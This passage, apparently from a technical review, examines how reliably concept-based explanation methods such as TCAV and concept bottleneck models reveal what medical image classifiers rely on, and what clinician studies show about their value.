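The measure becomes less sensitive when concept examples are scarce. *Best of both worlds* compares the measure's value in a network that needs a concept with its value in one that does not. The difference fell from 45 to 15 per cent when the researchers reduced the concept examples from 30 per activation to one for every ten activations. Medical concept sets often have even fewer examples per activation. For example, 100 images for the 2,048 pooled activations of a ResNet50 is about one for every 20. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the concept images restored part of the lost sensitivity.

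In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted misleading signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, they added a hospital tag to the X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They then added the tag to images that a network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as reliant on the tag if it moved more than 85 per cent of those images into the tagged class.

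TCAV detected the tag and a striped pattern when the researchers tested for them, but it missed a blurred background even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the scores for a network that relied on a planted signal did not differ significantly from those for a normal network. In a study with 200 participants, people rated whether they would recommend a faulty dog classifier, with 5 meaning definitely. The median rating was 4 among those who saw no explanation, 3 among those who saw TCAV scores without a hint, and 2 among those who saw the scores and knew what signal to look for. TCAV is therefore useful for confirming a suspected fault, but an analyst who does not already suspect the fault can easily miss it.

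### Pasting instruments into images of the gut

The strongest check on a claim that a network uses a concept is to change that concept in the input and observe the prediction. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, did this after two explanation methods had disagreed. Their ResNet152 network classified images from inside the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. It correctly classified 95.3 per cent of the test images and 88.0 per cent of 100 images from other collections. Early experiments suggested that it reacted to black corners and bright reflections, so the researchers cropped the images and adjusted their contrast.

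The researchers tested the concepts "polyp" and "instrument" with 20 pairs of example sets, each containing 45 images. Instruments appear in both normal and abnormal images and do not indicate health or disease. To separate the concepts, the researchers included 20 images with instruments in both the positive and the negative sets for "polyp", and did the same with polyps for "instrument". The TCAV score for "polyp" was 1 for the abnormal class and 0 for the normal class in every run, while the score for "instrument" was not significant.

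The other method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), calculates how much a single channel of the network contributed to a prediction and where in the image that contribution came from. It indicated that instruments counted in favour of "normal". The researchers then cut insertion tubes out of some images and pasted them into images without instruments:

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy with a pasted tube |
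|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 0.943 | 0.783 |
| Normal | 0.949 | 0.967 |

Adding tubes pushed the network's predictions towards "normal", and it missed 22 per cent of the abnormal images, up from 6 per cent. The CRP results had suggested this effect, but the TCAV results had not.

Five gastroenterologists also reviewed the explanations, and three liked the TCAV plots. The scores seemed to match what doctors would expect, but this is not reassuring, because it is medically plausible that instruments should not matter, and nobody would have questioned the result without the pasting test. Storås and colleagues concluded that the explanations were not ready for clinical use but could help developers.

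### Why TCAV may have missed the instruments

Storås and colleagues point to a difference in how the methods represent a concept. TCAV combines all the channels in a layer into one direction, which a linear classifier may estimate badly. CRP examines one channel at a time, which works only if a single channel represents the concept. However, the two methods were not independent, because the researchers picked the CRP channels from those with the largest weights in TCAV's CAVs. The CAVs therefore did contain relevant information about instruments.

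The choice of layer is another possible explanation. They analysed the last convolutional layer, after which a ResNet has only linear steps, so each CAV can score only 0 or 1. Schnoor and colleagues describe such all-or-nothing scoring as overconfident. Since "instrument" was insignificant, the 20 CAVs must have disagreed in direction. Even 14 of the 20 pointing towards "normal" would have been weak evidence, because 20 coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 12 per cent of the time.

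"Instrument" may also be too broad a concept. CRP linked instruments marked with the number 20 to the abnormal class, and for bright white instruments the most relevant channels did not represent instruments. If some instruments count towards "normal" and others towards "abnormal", the effect measured with a single CAV can average out to almost zero, while pasting in only insertion tubes would still have a clear effect.

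The network may have linked instruments with "normal" because the researchers had added 700 everyday photographs from ImageNet to the normal class, which could have taught it that manufactured objects are a sign of a normal image. The researchers did not test this explanation. Their article is also inconsistent about the disagreement, placing it in the normal class at one point and in the abnormal class at another.

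### When edited images look unnatural

Edited images may be unlike anything in the network's training data. A pasted tube can have hard edges or the wrong lighting, and the network may be reacting to those. Accuracy rose slightly for normal images, however, whereas a general disruption from editing should have lowered it for both classes. This does not rule out the possibility that some tubes were pasted over polyps, which would hide the evidence of disease and push the prediction towards "normal" even if the network did not use tubes as a cue.

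A control patch can separate these effects. The analyst pastes a piece of healthy tissue with the same outline into the same place and subtracts its effect:

effect of the tube = (fall in accuracy with the tube) − (fall in accuracy with the patch)

If the patch had lowered accuracy on abnormal images from 0.943 to 0.900, the tube itself would account for the remaining 0.117 (0.160 − 0.043). The article's main text reports no such control, so the size of the instrument effect is uncertain.

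Adebayo and colleagues largely avoided the problem because their networks had already seen the same artificial tags in training. Another solution is to use real pairs of images, such as two frames from one examination, taken just before and just after an instrument comes into view. Clinical signs are harder to change, because nobody can remove irregular streaks from a lesion and photograph it again, and an image generator that removes them may also alter the colour or the border. TCAV has a similar weakness, since a step along a CAV can lead to activations that no real image would produce, and the analyst has no picture to inspect for mistakes.

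## Models that predict through concepts: noisy labels and hidden information

With a CBM, an analyst can check how a concept affects the prediction by changing the concept's predicted value by hand. This is much simpler than pasting a tube into a photograph, as in the previous section. The check is informative only if the predicted value responds to that concept, which depends on the concept labels used in training. Even experts often disagree about clinical signs, so some of those labels are bound to be wrong.

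### How wrong concept labels affect a CBM

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, corrupted the labels of two image collections. One was the bird collection that Koh and colleagues had used, with 200 species and 112 attributes, and the other had 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. They flipped each concept label with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and replaced the same share of class labels at random. They then trained a network to predict the concepts from the images, and a separate linear classifier to predict the class from the concept labels.

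| Labels changed | Birds: concept accuracy | Birds: class accuracy | Animals: concept accuracy | Animals: class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

Wrong concept labels alone did almost as much damage as wrong concept and class labels together. On the bird images, class accuracy collapsed while concept accuracy fell by only 11 points. Concept accuracy is an average over 112 predictions per image, so a fall from 96.5 to 85.4 per cent raises the number of wrong concepts in each image from about 4 (112 × 0.035) to about 16 (112 × 0.146). The classifier can tolerate a few errors, but similar species differ in only a few attributes, so 16 errors can easily turn the description of one bird into that of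 another.

The classifier's accuracy depends on which concepts are wrong as well as how many. With clean labels, the animal network got about 18 of its 85 concepts wrong in each image, yet the classifier still identified the right animal 86 per cent of the time.

For one species, Le Conte's sparrow, Park and colleagues found that about 23 per cent of the concepts lost more accuracy than the average, and they call these concepts susceptible. In the bird data with 40 per cent noise, accuracy was 39.6 per cent for susceptible concepts and 98.6 per cent for the rest. If 23 per cent is typical, about 26 concepts cause nearly all of the errors. Susceptible concepts also matter most to the classifier. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight were all susceptible.

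Park and colleagues suspect that these concepts are ambiguous or rare. An accuracy below 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question suggests something more specific, namely that the network answers "absent" by default. Suppose a fifth of the images show a concept. After 40 per cent of the labels have flipped, the share labelled "present" is:

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44

This is still less than half, so a network that has not learned to recognise the concept is most accurate if it always predicts "absent". It is then right for 80 per cent of the images but wrong for every image that shows the concept. A network can therefore reach a concept accuracy of 85 per cent while having learned very little about its rarer concepts, so reports should give the accuracy for "present" and "absent" separately.

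### What corrections can recover

Noisy training labels also limit how much a user can improve accuracy by correcting the concepts. Park and colleagues simulated a user who replaces all 112 predicted concept values with the true ones. With clean training labels, this raised class accuracy on the birds to 99.8 per cent. With 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent noise, it reached 98.4, 95.7, 89.4 and 53.1 per cent. Because the corrected concept values are perfect, the remaining errors come from the classifier, which learned the relation between concepts and species from noisy labels. At 40 per cent noise, accuracy after full correction is lower than the clean model's accuracy without corrections. Networks trained on noisy labels were also more sensitive to mistakes by the user.

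No doctor will check 112 values for every patient, so the order of the corrections matters. Park and colleagues rank the concepts by entropy, which measures how undecided the network is. For a predicted probability p, it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit and one of 0.95 has 0.29 bits, so the user would check the concept predicted at 0.5 first. The researchers combined this ranking with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights where the error stays low even if they change slightly. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error most, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. The table gives class accuracy on the birds.

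| Training and order of correction | Clean labels: none / ten corrected | 20% noise: none / ten corrected | 40% noise: none / ten corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, random order | 74.3% / 76.8% | 50.3% / 62.1% | 4.0% / 6.3% |
| Standard, most uncertain first | 74.3% / 87.0% | 50.3% / 82.0% | 4.0% / 10.7% |
| Sharpness-aware, most uncertain first | 79.0% / 90.9% | 54.2% / 85.1% | 5.0% / 12.4% |

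At 20 per cent noise, ten well-chosen corrections more than make up for the loss caused by the noise. At 40 per cent, neither measure helps much. Sharpness-aware training adds 4.7 points with clean labels and 3.9 points with 20 per cent noise, so it seems to improve training in general rather than counter noise specifically. The ranking works only if the network is uncertain where it is likely to be wrong, and Park and colleagues warn that this may not hold when data are scarce.

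### Class information hidden in the concepts

Training the concept network and the classifier jointly seems at first to solve the problem. The table compares joint training with the independent training used so far and with sequential training, where the classifier learns from the predicted concepts.

| Training on the birds | 20% noise: concept accuracy | 20% noise: class accuracy | 40% noise: concept accuracy | 40% noise: class accuracy |
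|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 91.6% | 50.3% | 85.4% | 4.0% |
| Sequential | 91.6% | 59.3% | 85.4% | 6.1% |
| Joint | 78.4% | 69.2% | 57.3% | 50.1% |

At 40 per cent noise, the jointly trained model predicts the right species half the time, although its concept predictions are not much better than random guessing. On the animal data, it reaches a class accuracy of 81.7 per cent with a concept accuracy of 57.4 per cent. The classifier receives only the concept values, so these values must contain information about the class that is largely unrelated to the concepts they are named after.

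Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it using the mutual information I. A concept leaks information about the task if its predicted value Ĉ reveals more about the class Y than its true value C does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Suppose 50 melanomas and 50 benign lesions all have irregular streaks. A network outputs 0.95 for "irregular streaks" when the lesion is a melanoma and 0.75 when it is benign. Both values count as "present", so concept accuracy is 100 per cent. The true concept label is the same for all 100 lesions, so it contains no information about the diagnosis, and I(C; Y) is 0. But a classifier with a cut-off at 0.85 gets every diagnosis right, so I(Ĉ; Y) is 1 bit. The explanation "melanoma, because of irregular streaks" would be false, and this could not be detected from any accuracy figure.

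Leakage also makes corrections dangerous. If a dermatologist confirms that one of the benign lesions has streaks and sets the value to 1, the model's diagnosis changes to melanoma.

Rounding the values to 0 or 1 before they reach the classifier would stop the leak in this example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" CBMs as an ad hoc way of limiting information. Rounding is not a complete solution when there are many concepts, because eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code, and the errors of a model with 112 concepts could contain such a code.

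A direct test for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The labels then contain no information about the image or its class, so a model that still classifies well must get its information some other way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used tests of this kind and found strong leakage in label-free CBMs, whose concept labels come from a vision-language model. The classifier had used the exact sizes of the concept values to predict the class.

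Numerical measures of leakage need more care, because a model can score low even when its concepts explain nothing about its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the class than the true ones do. An ordinary CBM scored 0.052. A variant called ECBM had the lowest score, 0.002, because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts.

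### Swapping the parts of two models

If two CBMs have learned the same concepts, the classifier of one should work with the concept detector of the other. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this by training five models with different random seeds, combining each detector with each classifier, and comparing the accuracy of the original and mixed pairs. Mixed pairs should be less accurate if a detector encodes information in a way that only its own classifier can use.

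They ran the test on the birds and on artificial images of coloured shapes with 10 concepts and 5 classes. They trained all models jointly. For the shapes, they also varied the weight of the concept labels relative to the class labels in training.

| Images | Weight of concept labels | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, swapped pairs | Concepts that match the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1 | 70.7% | 70.2% | 95.7% |
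| Shapes | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Shapes | 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| Shapes | 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

On the bird data, swapping lowered accuracy by half a point. On the shapes data with a weight of 0.01, the original models were almost perfect, but the swapped ones did no better than guessing among five classes. Even with the true concepts as input, their classifiers were right only 23 per cent of the time. The original models' accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem.

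The good result for the birds does not show that the detectors recognise each attribute. In Koh and colleagues' version of the data, every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, so a detector could recognise the species from its overall appearance and output the matching list, including leg colour when the legs are hidden. If all five detectors did this, they would produce the same lists and their classifiers would be interchangeable. The swap test can detect codes that are peculiar to one model, but not shortcuts that all the models share, such as relying on a spurious feature that accompanies the concept throughout the training data.

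Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tried to prevent private codes by training one detector with five classifiers, each given the concept values with a random fifth set to zero. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy after swapping rose from 26 to 49 per cent. The concepts still matched the labels only 62 per cent of the time, so the models became more alike without learning much more about the concepts.

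The five detectors also help check individual predictions. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, they gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 for "grey legs", and the model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird, which is also dark. In general, predictions were more often wrong when the detectors disagreed. A hospital could use such disagreement to decide which cases a doctor should check, although training five models takes five times as much computing as training one.

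Nobody seems to have applied the swap test to models trained on noisy concept labels. Park and colleagues' jointly trained bird model would be a good candidate, because its concept accuracy at 40 per cent noise is close to that of the shape models that failed the test.

### Random concepts that classify well

A post-hoc CBM needs less training because it keeps an existing network fixed. Its concept layer usually has one direction per concept and computes each concept's value by projecting the network's activations onto that direction. A new classifier then predicts the class from these values. The directions can be CAVs trained on a separate collection such as Broden. Alternatively, a vision-language model can label the task's own images, and the concept layer learns from those labels.

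In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained only the classifier. As they added random directions, class accuracy approached that of the original network without a concept layer. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of photographs in 100 classes, post-hoc CBMs with real concepts did only slightly better than those with the same number of random directions.

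A layer with two activations, a₁ and a₂, shows how this is possible. Suppose two arbitrary directions have the labels "streaks" and "dark border":

streaks = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂

dark border = 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂

These two equations can be solved for the activations, so nothing has been lost. If the original network computed its output as a₁ + 2a₂, the new classifier can reproduce it exactly:

a₁ + 2a₂ = 2.2 × streaks − 0.4 × dark border

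In the explanation, streaks would now count strongly for the class and a dark border slightly against it, although neither value is related to the concept it is named after.

Schmalwasser and colleagues proved that the same reconstruction works in general if the activations lie in a flat m-dimensional subspace, the concept layer has at least m random directions, and the rest of the network is linear. In real networks, activations seem to vary in far fewer dimensions than there are activations, and a related theorem gives a similar result when they lie on a curved shape. A post-hoc CBM with a few hundred concepts may therefore preserve most of the information in the network's activations, whatever the concepts are called. Reports of a post-hoc CBM's class accuracy should also include its accuracy with random directions.

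To judge the concepts themselves, Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the images of the task. More often, faithfulness means instead that an explanation agrees with what the network does. They measured faithfulness in their sense on the artificial Elements images, where the true concepts are known. They also replaced the trained classifier with a fixed rule, such as "red, striped and triangular means class 1", because a trained classifier can adapt to wrong concept values.

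| How the concept layer was trained | Concept accuracy on task images | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images where all objects share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Images where at least one object has the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
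| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every trained classifier was almost perfect, even when its concepts were nearly useless. With labels from Grounding DINO, a model that detects objects from text descriptions, the fixed rule barely beat guessing among the 36 classes, although concept accuracy was 85 per cent. Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts in these artificial images. A layer trained on its labels probably predicted "absent" too often, which would produce high concept accuracy but very low class accuracy, as 40 per cent noise did on the birds.

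Leakage can occur even when the concepts are correct. The concept layer trained on task images with correct labels made no errors, but its trained classifier still used additional information in the concept values. An analyst therefore has to check separately whether the concepts are correct and whether the classifier uses only the concepts.

### When the concept images differ from the task images

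The first four rows of the table differ only in the images used to train the concept layer. All the labels were correct, but directions learned from abstract patterns did not transfer well to the task. Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the images change while the definition of the concept stays the same. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a result from the theory of transfer learning to limit the damage:

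error on task images ≤ error on concept images + d/2 + sampling term + best shared error

The quantity d measures how much the network's representations of the two sets of images differ. The sampling term shrinks as both sets grow. The best shared error is the lowest combined error that a single concept layer can reach on the two sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat it as negligible because the concept means the same in both.

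To estimate d, the analyst trains another simple classifier, a discriminator, to tell from the activations whether an image comes from the concept set or the task. If its error is ε, then:

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

A discriminator that can only guess has an error of 0.5, so d is 0 and there is no sign of a shift. With an error of 0.1, d is 1.6 and the upper bound on the error for the task images is more than 80 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so the bound guarantees nothing. The estimate is more useful for comparing collections. Across four sets of Elements images, its correlation with the actual loss of accuracy was above 0.9. For the birds and Broden it was above 0.85, but that figure comes from only four pairings, two of which compare a collection with itself.

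The discriminator needs no concept labels for the task images, so it is a practical check when an analyst has to use concept examples from another hospital. It works equally well in a TCAV analysis. The analyst must measure ε, like probe accuracy, on held-out images.

The discriminator may raise a false alarm by detecting a difference in image quality that does not affect the concept. It also misses errors in the concept layer when two hospitals use similar cameras but define an atypical pigment network differently.

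### Why random errors can cancel and systematic ones do not

Labels from a vision-language model avoid the shift, since the model labels the task images directly, but they introduce errors of their own. Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when such errors matter. For a linear concept layer with the usual loss, each image pushes the weights by the prediction error multiplied by the activations. Training on noisy labels stops when these pushes cancel on average:

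average of (prediction − noisy label) × activations = 0

At the same weights, the push that the true labels would give is:

average of (prediction − true label) × activations = average of (noisy label − true label) × activations

If the right-hand side is zero, the layer is also the best one for the true labels. This happens when the noisy labels are correct, or when their errors are unrelated to the activations. If a vision-language model labels every image of water as containing a boat, its errors are related to the activations, because these also respond to water, and the concept layer learns to detect water.

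In the experiments, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlated with the activations on both Elements and the birds, while random flips did not. However, the strength of the correlation poorly predicts the damage. Grounding DINO did slightly better than the other two on this measure, but its concepts gave by far the worst result with the fixed rule. Calculating the correlation also requires some true labels, so an expert must still label a sample.

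Strictly speaking, even random flips do not meet the condition. A flip can only turn "present" into "absent" or the reverse, so the direction of the error depends on the true concept. If a share r of the labels flips, the average label is 1 − r for images with the concept and r for images without it. With r = 0.25, a layer trained on enough images learns to output about 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0. These values are closer to 0.5 but still on the correct side of it, so random errors cancel in the sense that the answers remain right.

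This also explains most of the conflict with Park and colleagues, whose random flips did great harm. As in the earlier example of the two dermatologists, wrong labels shrink the gap between the two averages, here from 1 to 1 − 2r. To make up for that, the network needs more images by a factor of roughly:

1 / (1 − 2r)²

| Labels flipped | Gap between the averages | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many |
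| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times as many |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 times as many |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times as many |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times as many |

The bird collection has 5,994 training images. A concept that appears in a fifth of them has about 1,200 positive examples, which at 40 per cent noise are about as informative as 48 correctly labelled ones. The errors would cancel out with enough images, but 30 per species is too few. The animal collection has about 750 images per class, and at 20 per cent noise its class accuracy fell by only 4 points, compared with 24 for the birds. The effect was also mild in *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026), which trains CBMs on data held at several sites. With 30 per cent of the concept labels wrong, class accuracy stayed within 3.2 points of the clean result.

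The two studies also differed in what they trained. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted one linear layer on a fixed network that already recognised the simple colours, shapes and textures involved. Park and colleagues retrained an entire image network, which is large enough to memorise wrong labels. Their classifier also learned from the flipped concept labels but then received predicted concepts, which have a different pattern of errors. Sequential training avoids this mismatch, and at 30 per cent noise it raised class accuracy on the birds from 23 to 47 per cent without changing the concept predictions. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

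Systematic errors in concept labels can have little effect on class accuracy. Park and colleagues trained a CBM on attributes that ChatGPT listed for each bird species. These attributes matched the human labels only 21.8 per cent of the time, a figure so low for yes-or-no labels that it probably counts only the attributes marked as present. Class accuracy was still 68.5 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent for human labels. Every bird of a species received the same wrong attributes, so the attributes still identified the species. With such consistent errors, a developer would not see the sharp fall in class accuracy that can reveal other problems with the labels.

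In Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiment, the layer trained with 25 per cent of labels randomly flipped predicted the concepts with 98 per cent accuracy, but its directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the reference directions. Although the layer would be fine for detecting concepts, using one of its directions as a CAV in a TCAV analysis could give a meaningless score.

### What a CBM gains and what it costs in labels

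A CBM makes the prediction depend on the concept values, and its concept labels can also help the network learn the task when data are scarce. *ConceptM3oE* (2026) trained models on pathology data with and without concept labels. Those with concept labels did better on average at three reduced training sizes, but their advantage narrowed at the full size of 164 cases.

Models that predict through concepts need many more labels than TCAV. A full set of labels for the bird collection has about 670,000 entries (5,994 images × 112 concepts). A TCAV analysis of all 112 concepts needs 11,200 labels, with 50 concept examples and 50 labelled reference examples for each concept.

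Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, measured how CBMs perform with fewer concept labels. They used mammograms showing masses or calcifications and CT scans of lung nodules, with concepts such as the shape and margin of a lesion. Every image had a diagnosis, but only some patients had concept labels. The table gives averages over models with concept labels for 0, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of patients. Scores measure ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

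| Lesion | Standard CBM: diagnosis | Standard CBM: concepts | CBM with prior knowledge: diagnosis | CBM with prior knowledge: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.819 | 0.585 | 0.825 | 0.716 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.763 | 0.615 | 0.758 | 0.757 |
| Lung nodules | 0.672 | 0.547 | 0.773 | 0.629 |

For the breast lesions, the standard CBM diagnosed about as well as an ordinary network, although its concept predictions were not much better than chance. Ma and Gilhuijs improved these predictions by using how often each sign occurs in malignant and benign lesions. They set the classifier's starting weights from these frequencies and, for patients without concept labels, penalised the model if its average predictions did not match the frequencies.

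The saving in labels is smaller than it appears, because the frequencies came from the concept labels of all the training patients. With rough frequencies from general radiological knowledge, the concept score was 0.681 for masses and 0.726 for calcifications, still well above the standard CBM's scores.

Higher concept scores may partly reflect another form of leakage. If spiculated margins are more common in malignant masses, a model that outputs its estimate of malignancy under the name "spiculated" will score above 0.5 for that concept. Matching average frequencies does not prevent this. Ma and Gilhuijs could check for it by calculating the concept scores separately for malignant and benign lesions. Within each group, such a model would score closer to 0.5.

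Two vision-language models trained on medical images and reports scored about 0.50 for the concepts, no better than chance. A few expert labels can help correct such models. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model only to judge which images are similar. They then predict a new image's concepts from similar images that an expert has labelled. With expert labels for as little as 1 per cent of the data, their concept predictions were more accurate than those of CBMs that relied on the vision-language model's own labels. The method also estimates its uncertainty for each concept, so the expert can label the least certain ones next.

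Correcting concepts by hand improved diagnosis much more for lung nodules than for breast masses. In models trained with labels for 10 per cent of patients, Ma and Gilhuijs replaced every wrong concept with the true one. The diagnosis score rose from 0.764 to 0.903 for nodules but only from 0.825 to 0.836 for masses. A hospital would therefore gain little from asking radiologists to correct the concepts for masses, at least with this model.

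With so few labels, it is often better to explain an ordinary network afterwards than to train a CBM. A tenth of the mass images is about 130, which is too few to teach a standard CBM its concepts reliably but enough for a concept set of the usual size. The analyst can use those images to train and test the probes. If a CBM is needed so that doctors can correct its concepts, some expert labels should be held out of training to test those concepts, because diagnostic accuracy does not show whether they are right.

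## Deciding whether an explanation is fit for clinical or other high-stakes use

A hospital can use a concept-based explanation to look for faults in a network, to support the network's approval, or to help a doctor make a decision about one patient. The explanation must meet different requirements for each use, and the harm a wrong explanation can do also differs.

### Evidence for each use

Weak evidence is enough to start investigating a possible fault. If a TCAV score suggests that a network relies on rulers, the developer can add rulers to some images and see whether the predictions change, so a false alarm does little harm. A missed fault matters more. Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with planted signals showed that TCAV easily misses a fault that nobody thought to test for, so a search that finds no faults does not show that the network has none.

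An explanation used to support approval should apply to the version of the network under review and the patients it will serve. The reviewer needs to know how uncertain the concept score is, how many concepts the analyst tried, and what happened to the network's output when someone altered the concept in the input. The reviewer still needs evidence that the network diagnoses patients from other hospitals accurately, because a network can rely on the same signs as a dermatologist and still misjudge those signs.

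A class-wide TCAV score gives a doctor very little information about a single patient. Even from a score of 0.8 for irregular streaks, the doctor cannot tell whether the model's output for the new patient's lesion would respond to the concept as it did for most of the lesions the analyst scored, whether the lesion has streaks at all, or how much they contributed to the prediction. The analyst also calculated the score on lesions already known to be melanomas, whereas the doctor is still trying to find out whether the new lesion is one. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, therefore consider CAV analyses of a whole dataset suitable for quality assurance but not for explaining individual lesions.

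The analyst could apply the probe to the patient's own image, but a probe that is good enough for a TCAV analysis may be too weak for this. Suppose one in ten lesions at the clinic has irregular streaks, and the probe correctly classifies 75 per cent of the lesions with streaks and 75 per cent of those without. Among 1,000 lesions, it would give positive results for 75 that have streaks and 225 that do not, so three out of four positive results would be wrong.

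CBMs produce concept values for each patient, but a correct diagnosis does not mean these values are correct. *ReCAP* (2026) examines methods that obtain predicted concepts one at a time until confidence in the diagnosis is high enough. With the strongest existing method, 27 per cent of the correct diagnoses across five datasets rested on at least one wrong concept. The paper's method lowers this to 9.6 per cent. A doctor who relied on the listed concepts to plan treatment or write a report would pass these errors on, even though the diagnosis was right.

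### What clinicians gain

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Most (37) used heat maps or similar methods, and only six used concept-based explanations. About two thirds (33) had ten or fewer evaluators. The reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because they gave this rating to every study with fewer than ten evaluators. The table shows the results of the studies that measured an outcome directly.

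| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness for clinical work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference for a method | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clinicians mostly like explanations and say that they understand them. It is harder to tell whether explanations improve their decisions, because comparing explained AI with no AI doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. In one of the more reliable studies, which did separate them, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with 82.5 per cent accuracy on their own, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions and 88.5 per cent with predictions and heat maps. Most of the gain came from the predictions,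 and the further 0.8 points with heat maps were not statistically significant.

Ud Din and colleagues report promising results for the concept-based studies, but the groups of clinicians were small. In the largest study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal ultrasound scans useful in about three quarters of cases. In another, five gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations to heat maps, but the concept-based explanations came from Storås and colleagues' study, in which TCAV had missed the effect of instruments.

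The review's most informative comparison is between three studies of prostate MRI. In two of them, with ten radiologists each, heat maps and similar methods did not help. In one, the radiologists found the explanations hard to understand and blamed poor localisation, and in the other they detected no more lesions. In the third study, with seven readers, concept-based explanations had positive results for understanding, trust and scoring accuracy.

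That third study is *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2023). Its network justifies its classifications with features from PI-RADS, the standard scheme for scoring prostate lesions from 1 to 5. For lesions with the ambiguous score of 3, the network's help made non-expert readers 58 seconds faster and raised their confidence from 3.4 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging also reports an 18 per cent increase in accuracy and a 38 per cent increase in sensitivity for these readers. However, the gains came from predictions and explanations together, and experts judged only 80 per cent of the explanations correct. The three studies also used different networks and designs, so the contrast between them can't be attributed to the type of explanation alone.

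The review omits two larger studies of concept-based explanations. In one of them, by Chanda and colleagues (2024), 116 clinicians diagnosed photographs of moles and melanomas. The network predicted dermoscopic signs and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two signs of it. The clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 66.2 per cent when they first worked alone, 72.3 per cent when they then saw the network's diagnosis, and 73.2 per cent when they finally saw both the diagnosis and the signs. Adding the signs did not significantly improve accuracy, but it raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12 per cent and their trust in the system by about 18 per cent.

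Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, then found that explanations significantly improved the accuracy of 76 dermatologists, from 79.9 per cent with predictions alone to 82.7 per cent. They attribute the different result partly to a better network and to showing only the explanation in which the network was most confident. Each dermatologist assessed 16 images, so a gain of 2.8 points is equivalent to less than half an image more diagnosed correctly per dermatologist. The dermatologists also saw the same images in both phases and always received the explanations in the second, so seeing the images again may have contributed to the gain. The researchers consider this unlikely, citing evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images.

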